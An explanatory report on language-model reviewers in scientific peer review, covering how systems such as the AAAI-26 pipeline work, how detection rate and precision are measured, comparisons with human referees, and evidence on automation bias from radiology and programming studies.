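# Language-model reviewers as aids and hazards for people checking experiments

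## What model reviewers do and how their work is measured

A model reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools, asked to find faults in a scientific paper, its code or its results. A language model is a program that has learned to write text from very large amounts of it; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The work resembles that of a human referee, an outside expert who reads a manuscript before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. This system, called peer review, is short of people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice the previous year's number, and recruited a committee of over 28,000 people to handle them.

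People who must judge an experiment increasingly read a model's verdict before or while forming their own. Whether this helps them is disputed. Some researchers expect the model to catch what a hurried person would miss. Others worry that people check less carefully after a model has reviewed the paper, and still others would give weight only to criticisms that come with a test or calculation anyone can rerun. Much of the disagreement is about numbers, which depend on what the model was given and how people counted.

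### One review, step by step

Biswas and colleagues built the system that wrote one labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers in full review at AAAI-26. They describe it in enough detail for a reader to trace how it handles a single paper.

Software converts the paper's PDF into markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, tables and formulas, and the model receives both versions with instructions on when to use each. It then reviews the paper in five stages, looking for problems in the story, the presentation, the evaluations (the experiments and comparisons), the correctness of the mathematics and algorithms, and the significance of the work. Each stage has its own instructions and also receives the instructions and results of earlier stages. The model can write and run short Python programs during the evaluation and correctness stages, for instance to test a formula. During the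 significance stage it can search the web for earlier work, but its instructions restrict it to citing published work from relevant venues.

The model drafts a review from all this, then checks the draft for unsupported claims, missing details and statements that do not match the paper, and revises it. Another automatic check flags problems such as a revealed author identity or a missing section, and a person inspects them. Every finished review contains the paper's title, a synopsis, a summary of the review, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and the references. It gives no score and no recommendation to accept or reject. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper.

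Each entry in the list of weaknesses is a critique, meaning one criticism of one aspect of a paper or program. For measurement, a review is a list of critiques.

The input did not include the authors' code, data or logs. The Python interpreter could therefore be used to check that a formula yields the number printed beside it, but not that the experiment produced that number.

Many model reviewers are simpler than the AAAI pipeline. For part of their study, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) gave each of three models a manuscript and a single set of instructions, and used the report it produced in one pass. They switched off web search so that the models could not look up the real reviews. Both this setup and the AAAI pipeline are called AI review, but a result for one may not hold for the other. Biswas and colleagues built their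 pipeline because, in their experience, simply asking an off-the-shelf model to review a paper does not produce a good review.

### Papers, code and reruns

The AAAI system used a model to read manuscripts and comment on them. The model can detect a statistical test that does not suit the data, a table whose rows do not add up, or a conclusion that goes further than the experiment allows. It cannot check whether the authors did what they report.

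Code critique starts from the program instead, sometimes with its tests and output logs. Suppose a team trains a classifier and reports 94% accuracy on examples not used in training. Their script splits the data into a training part and a test part and only then removes duplicates within each part, so copies of some test examples remain in the training data. The team may sincerely believe they removed duplicates and kept the two parts separate, and say so in the paper. A reviewer would have to read the script to find the fault, and might then find it in a minute. A code critique typically points to particular lines and explains what goes wrong when they run.

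In reproducibility checking, the model works as an agent, running commands over many steps and reacting to the results. It tries to reproduce the published numbers from the data, using the original code or code it rebuilds from the paper's description. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) recounts a contentious case from the autumn of 2026. An anonymous author used two agents, one based on Claude and the other on ChatGPT, to replicate analyses by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and had a third agent check the results. The author published a post summarizing the problems the agents reported but did not share the data or code, so readers could not rerun the agents' analyses. Zucman called the post, and above all its promotion by the economist Tyler Cowen, a hit job.

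A successful rerun shows only that the code and data produce these numbers, and the experimental design could still be hopeless. The three jobs therefore need separate tests, and a model that does well at one may do badly at another.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a researcher plants ten errors in a published paper, so that their exact locations are known. A model reviewer reads the altered paper and returns 30 critiques, six of which each identify a different planted error. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of known errors that the reviewer finds, in this case six out of ten, or 60%.

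Precision is the share of the reviewer's critiques that are correct. If the other 24 critiques in the example are all wrong, precision is six out of 30, or 20%, and the reader has to deal with 24 false alarms, which are critiques that report an error that is not there. But published papers can also contain mistakes that nobody planted. If an expert works through the 24 critiques and concludes that nine describe real mistakes of this kind, precision becomes 15 out of 30, or 50%, with 15 false alarms left. The model and its detection rate are the same in both cases, so precision changed only because more expert labour went into checking the critiques.

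Detection rates are easier to obtain than precision, because measuring precision requires experts to verify every flagged issue by hand. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and could identify which ones each system caught, but did not measure false alarms because of the checking required.

A detection rate is hard to interpret without a precision figure, because a reviewer can catch more errors by making more complaints. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to pick out and rank the passages most likely to contain a serious error. GPT-5, the best of the five, had the planted error among its top three passages 19.2% of the time and among its top ten 39.1% of the time, so counting more passages roughly doubled its detection rate. Fichtl and colleagues found a similar effect when they measured how many of the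 weaknesses raised by human reviewers also appeared in a model's review. GPT-5 covered more of them than a typical human reviewer did, but its reviews contained a median of 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 for the humans, and most of its advantage disappeared after correcting for length.

Precision can mislead because it depends on how many errors there are to find. If the reviewer in the example checked a paper with a single real mistake, found it, and still raised 15 false alarms, its precision would fall to about 6%. Litvak's papers each had ten planted errors, probably more than most manuscripts contain, so precision measured on papers like those would overstate the precision of a reviewer used mostly on cleaner ones.

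It is hard to plant errors that make a useful test. Models caught nearly everything in Litvak's first batch, and the test became useful only after Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it, for example removing the sentence that explained how the authors had calculated their main outcome. Xi and colleagues had models write errors that would each invalidate one of a paper's central claims, and filtered out trivial edits. They used only papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. Using accepted papers made it less likely that a model would lose marks for reporting a genuine flaw instead of the planted one. Using recent papers made it less likely that the correct version was in the models' training data, where a model might have memorised it.

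Someone must also decide what counts as detecting an error. Xi and colleagues require the model to locate the passage that contains the error. Litvak used another language model to judge whether a comment corresponded precisely to a planted error, and checked a few of the decisions by hand. A more lenient judge produces a higher detection rate, which is one reason rates from different benchmarks differ. Litvak also acknowledges that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones researchers make by accident, or how common each kind is in real papers.

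### What human referees catch

A detection rate of 60% should be compared with that of human referees, who also miss many errors. The main figures on human referees come from the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. They sent the papers to the journal's own reviewers some months apart. Two researchers who did not know who had written each review counted the major errors it had caught, and their counts agreed closely.

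In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers reported on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33%. Individual reviewers differed a great deal. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. Reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, which defeats the purpose of a randomised trial because something other than chance influences which patients get which treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with under 40% of those who did not recommend rejection, for every paper.

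Training reviewers did little to improve their work. After a day's workshop or a self-study package, reviewers in the 2004 analysis found about three major errors in the second paper, against 2.13 for colleagues without training, and six months later the benefit was no longer apparent. Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Changing the rules of anonymity did not help either. In an earlier trial, 221 reviewers commented on an average of two weaknesses in a test paper, and knowing who had written it or having to sign their reports did not change that number. Reviewers seem to be even worse at noticing omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

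The *BMJ* figure of about a third is a fair estimate of the share of errors that referees report, but it may underestimate the share they could find. Schroter and colleagues suspect that some reviewers stopped once they had enough to condemn the paper. This affects any comparison with a model, because a referee who has found three fatal flaws has little reason to write down a fourth, whereas a model instructed to list every error will continue. The reviewers were also unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made them less careful or more so.

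The figure is also for one referee, and journals usually ask two or three. If each catches 30% of the errors independently of the others, two together catch 51% and three catch 66%. Real panels will do worse, because some errors are hard for everybody. Shared misses, where several reviewers overlook the same errors more often than chance would produce, limit what an additional reviewer, human or model, can add.

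The *BMJ* papers also reported clinical trials, with errors chosen by medical researchers. Comparing their 30% with a model's score on psychology or machine-learning papers therefore gives only a rough sense of scale. A proper comparison would require giving the same altered papers to human reviewers and the model.

### Where model reviewers are in use

Fichtl and colleagues checked the reviewer policies of 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals in May 2026 and found two venues that were running AI-assisted review themselves, AAAI and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*. They also note that ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for computational linguistics conferences, trialled a support tool for reviewers called REVAS that month. *NEJM AI*, a sister journal of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, has a fast track that combines human and AI review and handles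 selected papers within seven days, according to the newsletter Scalene, which reported on it after the journal described it in November 2025. In economics, Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, told members of the American Economic Association in August that its journals would run Refine, a commercial service, on papers that have received, or are close to receiving, an invitation to revise and resubmit. The journals use it only as a technical check, not to judge a paper's importance or screen submissions en masse, and authors choose which of its suggestions to act on. The Econometric Society also uses Refine, according to a company statement in Society Speaks' *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026). NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, set up a randomised experiment for 2026 in which consenting reviewers work without a model, with a model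 and minimal guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from.

Most of these arrangements are official additions to human review. The rules on referees' own use of AI vary. In the survey by Fichtl and colleagues, 58% of medical journals and 21% of AI conferences prohibit reviewers from using AI. About half of the conferences allow it in part, mainly for help with language, and 27% have no policy. The American Economic Review expects referees' reports to reflect their own careful reading and requires them to disclose any AI use. Practice is looser than these rules suggest. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers reported using AI during peer review. Some of the recent "human" reviews that researchers compare models against may therefore be partly the work of models.

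## The view that model reviewers strengthen human checking

The case for model reviewers starts from a shortage of careful readers. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) accept that checking by people remains the ideal, but argue that people cannot check research as fast as it is now produced with AI's help. By their count, total submissions to three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, rose from about 17,000 in 2020 to 45,000 in 2025 and 74,000 in 2026, though the last figure is partly an estimate. In theoretical computer science, a referee may need days to check one paper's proofs line by line, and referees at STOC, a leading conference in that field, rarely check proofs in full.

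Much of what a referee could check lies outside the paper. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and about three quarters of them came with source code. Half of the papers had 18 code files or more, and one had 8,285. Few unpaid referees will open those files, but a model can do so for every submission. On this view, people still make the decision, but if the model raises valid points they would have missed, they have more information and can spend the time saved on questions of judgement.

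Model reviewers strengthen human checking only if their critiques are correct and add to what people already notice, and if people act on them. Each of the main studies tests part of this argument.

### Comments on reviews at ICLR 2025

The largest experiment ran in the autumn of 2024, during peer review for ICLR 2025. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of each paper's reviews were selected to receive comments from a model. Of the 44,831 reviews, 22,467 were selected and 18,946 received comments. The system classified most of the other selected reviews as already well written.

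A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 posted comments on a review an hour after the reviewer submitted it. Only that reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the comments. Two copies of the model read the paper and the review and drafted comments. A third merged the drafts, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking comments, and a fifth put the result in a standard format. The system looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. For example, one reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with Llama 2 results, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

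Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, about 18% of those the system made. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviews selected for comments, and the reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

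Two AI researchers then compared 100 reviews before and after revision without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The pairs came only from reviewers who had taken up more than 60% of the suggestions they received, and nearly three quarters of the reviewers who received comments made no real change. The result therefore doesn't show how well the whole programme worked, although Zou and Thakkar present it that way in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the summary on the conference's blog.

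The trial is good evidence that a model can prompt busy reviewers to write more clearly, but poor evidence that models help people catch errors, because the system commented on reviews and not on papers. Thakkar and colleagues deliberately did not design it to suggest new points, so a reviewer who had overlooked a fatal flaw in an experiment would have received advice only on how to word their other comments. The system could correct reviewers who had misread a paper, as in the Llama case, but it rarely did, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it.

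Reviewers' own accounts fit this reading. For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had received the comments and interviewed nine of them. The average usefulness rating was 4.24 out of 7, not significantly different from the neutral midpoint of 4. The revisions reviewers mentioned most often were added explanations or examples, followed by clearer wording. One wrote, "Some language changes, but not my decisions". More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The sample is small, and 57% of it had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial, so these neutral ratings came from people who had used the tool more than most.

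### A model review for every paper at AAAI-26

The AAAI-26 pilot, described in the previous section, used GPT-5 to review papers. The GPT-5 review accompanied at least two human reviews in the first phase, and the senior committee members who chose which papers went forward could read all of them.

Biswas and colleagues asked authors and committee members to rate the reviews and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about model reviews and the rest about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from −2 to 2. Model reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest gaps for accurately identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Human reviews scored better on the other three because respondents thought the model was more likely to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors of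 its own, and offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

Among committee members, 47% agreed that the model had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 21% disagreed. Slightly more, 49%, agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Supporters of model reviewers can fairly cite both figures, since a second reader is most useful when it notices different things. But only 14% said the model's review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 56% said it had not. The new points may seldom have mattered enough to change anyone's mind, or the committee members may have already reached the same conclusion for other reasons.

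Respondents' satisfaction also doesn't show that the model caught real errors, because nobody checked the technical errors they credited to it. The respondents chose to take part, and authors favoured the model more strongly than committee members did. Authors whose papers failed in the first phase received the survey together with the rejection. The human reviews came with ratings that had counted towards that decision, but the model's review had none, which may have made it easier to like. The same caution applies to early results from *BMJ* group journals, published by the Peer Review Congress, in which model reviews scored 4.00 for constructiveness and human reviews 3.00.

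Biswas and colleagues did test for errors separately. They had GPT-5.4 edit the source files of 120 papers accepted for the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered copies with one planted error each. The errors fell into five categories that matched the pipeline's stages. The full system detected 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt without the stages. It did best on correctness errors (76%) and evaluation errors, such as missing comparisons and misread data (75%), and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). The significance stage had caught 53% of those, so the system dropped some errors it had found when it compiled the final review.

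One weakness of the test, which its makers found themselves, is that some of the planted errors were not worth raising. Two people inspected 35 of the errors and agreed that only 22 were real faults a reviewer should raise. They thought nine were too minor to mention and disagreed about four. Errors of presentation and significance were the least convincing, with both inspectors accepting three out of seven. The system also scored lowest in these categories, so its detection rate for errors that matter could well be higher than 64%, though a sample of 35 is too small to be sure. The test also measured only the system's own performance, since no human referee reviewed the altered papers, with or without the model's help.

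Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, cite the AAAI survey to support nearly the opposite conclusion, that today's systems should not write reviews. They studied ICLR 2026, where a detection tool had labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Across 8,015 papers that had at least one such review and at least one other, they compared how well the human and AI scores predicted acceptance. When one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, the average human score ranks the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, and the average AI score does so about 71% of the time. This is weaker evidence against AI reviewers than it looks, because people made the acceptance decisions and their scores would be expected to predict them better. The result doesn't show which reviewers were right about the science.

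Another experiment by Baumann and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They gave a model a paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite. The rewriting improved the style but not the science, yet AI reviewers scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average. A conference that relied on such scores would reward authors for polishing their prose. AAAI's model reviews don't include scores, the most obvious target for such rewriting, but nobody has shown that it wouldn't affect their written criticisms. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference. People will still make every decision, and assigned reviewers will now see the model's review only after they have submitted their own.

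### Experts judge the critiques one by one

Kim and colleagues studied whether each criticism in a review was any good, whereas the ICLR and AAAI studies mostly measured whether people liked the review. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 critiques of 82 papers. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences, and most had appeared in *Nature Communications*. The human critiques came from the journals' published referee reports. The model critiques came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each working as an agent that could open the manuscript, supplementary files and code, run commands and search the web. Kim and colleagues gave the models each manuscript as it stood before peer review and blocked the publishers' websites so that the models could not look up the corrected paper or the referees' reports.

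A scientist from the relevant subfield first decided whether a critique was correct, meaning the problem existed in the paper and the critique stated it clearly. The scientist then scored correct critiques for significance, from 0 for points better left out to 2 for those that would meaningfully improve the paper. If a critique was at least marginally significant, the scientist also judged whether it offered enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a critique fully positive if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and offers enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper, which gives two human standards for comparison.

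| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

About 14% of GPT-5.2's critiques were wrong or unclear, compared with 8% of the top-rated human referee's. GPT-5.2 still scored higher on the combined measure because its correct critiques were more often about something important. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro also scored higher than the top-rated human, but by margins small enough to be due to chance. All three models clearly beat the lowest-rated human, which matters because authors cannot choose their referees.

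The most useful result for this view is that about 26% of the models' critiques matched nothing that any human referee of the paper had raised. The scientists judged 82% of these unmatched critiques correct and 48% fully positive. Some came from work that referees tend to skip. For a paper on neural networks that approximate quantum wavefunctions, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the submitted code and found that a reader could not tell which of two formulations the researchers had run. The scientist who rated this critique was impressed and admitted to not inspecting code regularly, because it would take too much time. In their written comments, the scientists praised the models most often for statistical and methodological rigour, and second most often for reading the code.

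The three models together raised only 46% of the points that human referees had made and 59% of the fully positive ones, so an editor who replaced the referees with these models would have lost about four in ten of the best human criticisms. The models also repeated one another far more than human referees did, so a second or third model adds less than the first.

Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' complaints about the models into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 of 260 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper from CERN for not publishing enough detail to let outsiders reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps this material internally and does not expect authors to release it. Another 46 comments were about excessive or out-of-scope demands, and 37 were about critiques that said something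 was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, faulted a study of future air quality for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to correcting it.

Some of these mistakes are harder for a reader to catch than others. Anyone willing to search the air-quality paper can find the correction and discard the critique. A reader has to know how particle physicists work to discard the critique about CERN, and a referee from a neighbouring field might pass it on to the authors as a serious objection.

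The headline comparison of 60.0% and 48.2% may overstate the models' advantage. The models could submit at most five critiques per paper, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average and one contained 72. A referee who lists every small point lowers the share of their critiques rated fully positive, even if they make more good points than the model. The scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to critiques by the top-rated humans and 259 to critiques by GPT-5.2. The limit seems more likely to have helped the models on a measure based on shares, although Kim and colleagues regard it as a stricter standard for them.

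A later test by the same researchers suggests that the limit of five critiques per paper may matter less than this. They allowed GPT-5.4 up to 15, and it submitted about seven. The proportion judged good stayed around 95%, and the proportion of good human critiques that it also raised went up from 27% to 42%. However, another model judged the critiques in this test, apparently leniently. It approved 89% of GPT-5.2's critiques, whereas the human experts had rated 60% of that model's critiques fully positive.

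The ratings of significance are also less reliable than they appear. When two scientists rated the same critique, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60% of the time, and GPT-5.2's lead depends largely on significance. The scientists could tell which reviews came from models, since the study asked them to compare each model with the human referees. The models also had instructions to support every critique with quotations, while the journal referees did not, which probably explains some of the models' advantage on evidence.

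The finding that models raise valid points that referees miss still holds. But the referees wrote their reports without seeing the models' critiques, so the study cannot show whether the critiques would have improved their reviews.

### Errors that authors confirmed

Google's Paper Assistant Tool bears more directly on that question, although it helped authors instead of referees. Jayaram and colleagues offered it to people preparing submissions to STOC in November 2025 and to ICML in January 2026, and it reviewed more than 4,700 manuscripts. In its later form, the tool divides a paper into sections and assigns more computation to the harder ones. It checks each section with the whole paper as context, then merges the results and searches the web to remove references and theorems that do not exist. At both conferences it ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

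In a survey afterwards, 11.6% of 124 STOC respondents and 35.4% of 733 ICML respondents reported that the tool had found a significant error in their theoretical results, one that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, 31% had run new experiments because of its comments. One author described an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the team had missed for months and fixed with seven or eight pages of new material. Such reports are stronger evidence than a preference for one review over another, because the people who knew the work best checked the criticism and accepted that they had been wrong.

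These responses still come from a minority who chose to answer. If every response concerned a different paper and no silent author had found anything, about 270 papers, or 6% of those reviewed, would have confirmed errors. That is a minimum, and a respectable one for a single automated reading. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the errors the authors would have found by rereading the paper for an afternoon or giving it to a colleague. Only 56% of STOC respondents and 65% at ICML considered the comments mostly or entirely factual. Jayaram and colleagues call this a strong result, given how readily models invent things, but it means that a large minority of authors had to separate sound comments from a substantial number of unsound ones.

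Authors have good reason to do that sorting, since a real error in their paper will embarrass them and a false alarm only wastes their time. A referee who reads the same comments about a stranger's proof has less at stake and usually knows less about the details. In the NeurIPS experiment, referees get a model's help, but a referee who copied a convincing false alarm could still earn a good assessment from the area chair, the senior reviewer who oversees the paper.

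## The view that model reviewers weaken human checking

People who hold this view worry about what the referee does after reading a model's critiques, even if most of the critiques are correct and some are new. In the earlier example, a classifier's test data contain copies of its training data. A model given only the paper might return five sensible critiques about missing comparisons and weak statistics, and none about how the team split the data. Without the model's review, the referee might have wondered about the split and opened the script. After reading it, the referee already has five good points to send the authors, and may assume the data are fine because the review doesn't mention them, even though the model was never given the script.

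The problem grows when several people read the same review. In the earlier example, three independent referees each catch 30% of the errors and together catch 66%. If they all stop searching and rely on one model review that finds 42%, the panel catches fewer errors than before, even though each referee catches more, because all three now miss the same errors.

Baumann and colleagues make a version of this argument. They had AI reviewers assess 60 ICLR papers and measured how similar the reviews of each paper were in content and wording. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.882 for AI reviews and 0.811 for human ones, and the gap was wider when they compared only the weaknesses and questions. This measure cannot fully distinguish reviewers who notice the same fault from reviewers who use the same phrases, and the models did reuse phrases. For example, "how does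 the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. The result is consistent with the overlap between models' critiques described earlier, but it does not show that models overlook the same errors.

### Why people search less

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little. They concluded that both depend on attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work draws their attention away from the automated task.

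Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, like the referee who never opens the script. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, such as by repeating the model's complaint that CERN had not released its internal material. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts and novices make both kinds of error, as do teams and individuals. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. If that holds for peer review, a conference cannot solve the problem by telling referees to read carefully.

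Searching less can also be a reasonable response to a tool that usually works. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Unpaid referees with several papers to review and a deadline also have good reason to search less.

### Wrong advice about mammograms

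The clearest measurements come from radiology, where researchers can compare a reader's answer with a known diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

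When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all three levels of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

These figures show how strongly advice can sway an expert, but not how much harm the system did overall. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not include readings done without AI, so correct suggestions may have caused part of the gap by raising accuracy above its usual level. The system was also simulated, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

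A later experiment, reported by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) in *Automation bias in action*, included the missing baseline. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers detected a median of 71% of these unaided and 39% with the AI.

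On the missed cancers, the readers made 0.44 fixations a second with the AI and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half of the detections. Some readers may have looked at the right place but dismissed their own suspicion because the AI had flagged nothing there.

False alarms had the opposite effect from what automation bias would predict. Among 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 21% when working alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers concluded that makers of such systems should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. But the AI round always came second, and readers may instead have become less willing to call anything suspicious, which would have led them both to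 miss more cancers and to clear more healthy cases. A study that varied the order could distinguish between these explanations.

Commission errors do occur elsewhere. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers gave healthy scans the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely flagged an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without the false flag. Unlike a missed problem, a false alarm gives the reader a specific place to inspect, and someone with enough knowledge can reject it.

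AI support can improve radiologists' average performance and still cause them to miss cancers they would have found alone. The Radiological Society of North America describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women and detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. In another reader study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut reading time by 38% and raised specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared) by 28%, but sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell by 7%.

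### Programmers and referees

The size of these effects may not carry over to refereeing, because reading a mammogram takes under a minute while a referee may spend hours on a paper. Dissanayake and colleagues tested something closer to checking research code by asking 36 programmers to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions had warned participants that code could pass these checks and still be wrong.

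Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They took at least one step beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 tasks these steps were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program, for instance, ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, but rerunning the supplied example might not have.

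The effect of a visible failure also seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. The experiment had no group working without the agent or the passing checks, so although it shows that confident people checked the wrong things, it doesn't show that the agent made them check less. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They found that researchers using ChatGPT in 2024 caught fewer major coding errors than teams without it.

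The largest trial in peer review found that allowing language models had almost no effect. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some of the papers and reviewers at ICML 2026 either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Average paper scores were 3.31 and 3.32, acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and reviewers' confidence hardly differed. Reviews were slightly longer under the policy that allowed models.

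This result counts against the idea that any contact with a model damages a referee's judgement. It is weak evidence on whether model reviewers weaken human checking, because the permissive policy did not let reviewers ask a model for a paper's weaknesses, and the trial did not measure how many errors they found. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a prohibited use.

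### People with AI, against people or AI alone

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23.

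The negative figure is easy to misuse in this debate because it is relevant to whether a journal should let a model review papers without people. As long as people remain in charge, the relevant comparison is between people with AI help and people alone, and that result favours AI help.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. People working alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. At identifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the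 AI.

About 85% of the results in these experiments came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, so when a person and the AI disagreed, they could keep only one answer. A referee reviewing a paper can keep the model's good critiques and add others, which should make it easier for the two together to do better than either alone. People disagree about whether referees still look for other problems once they have the model's critiques.

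In *AutoAnalysis*, their October 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues again found that people and generative AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that this loss had disappeared when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that newer systems had solved the problem. In the update, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 across 420 papers. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination was worse than the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outliers.

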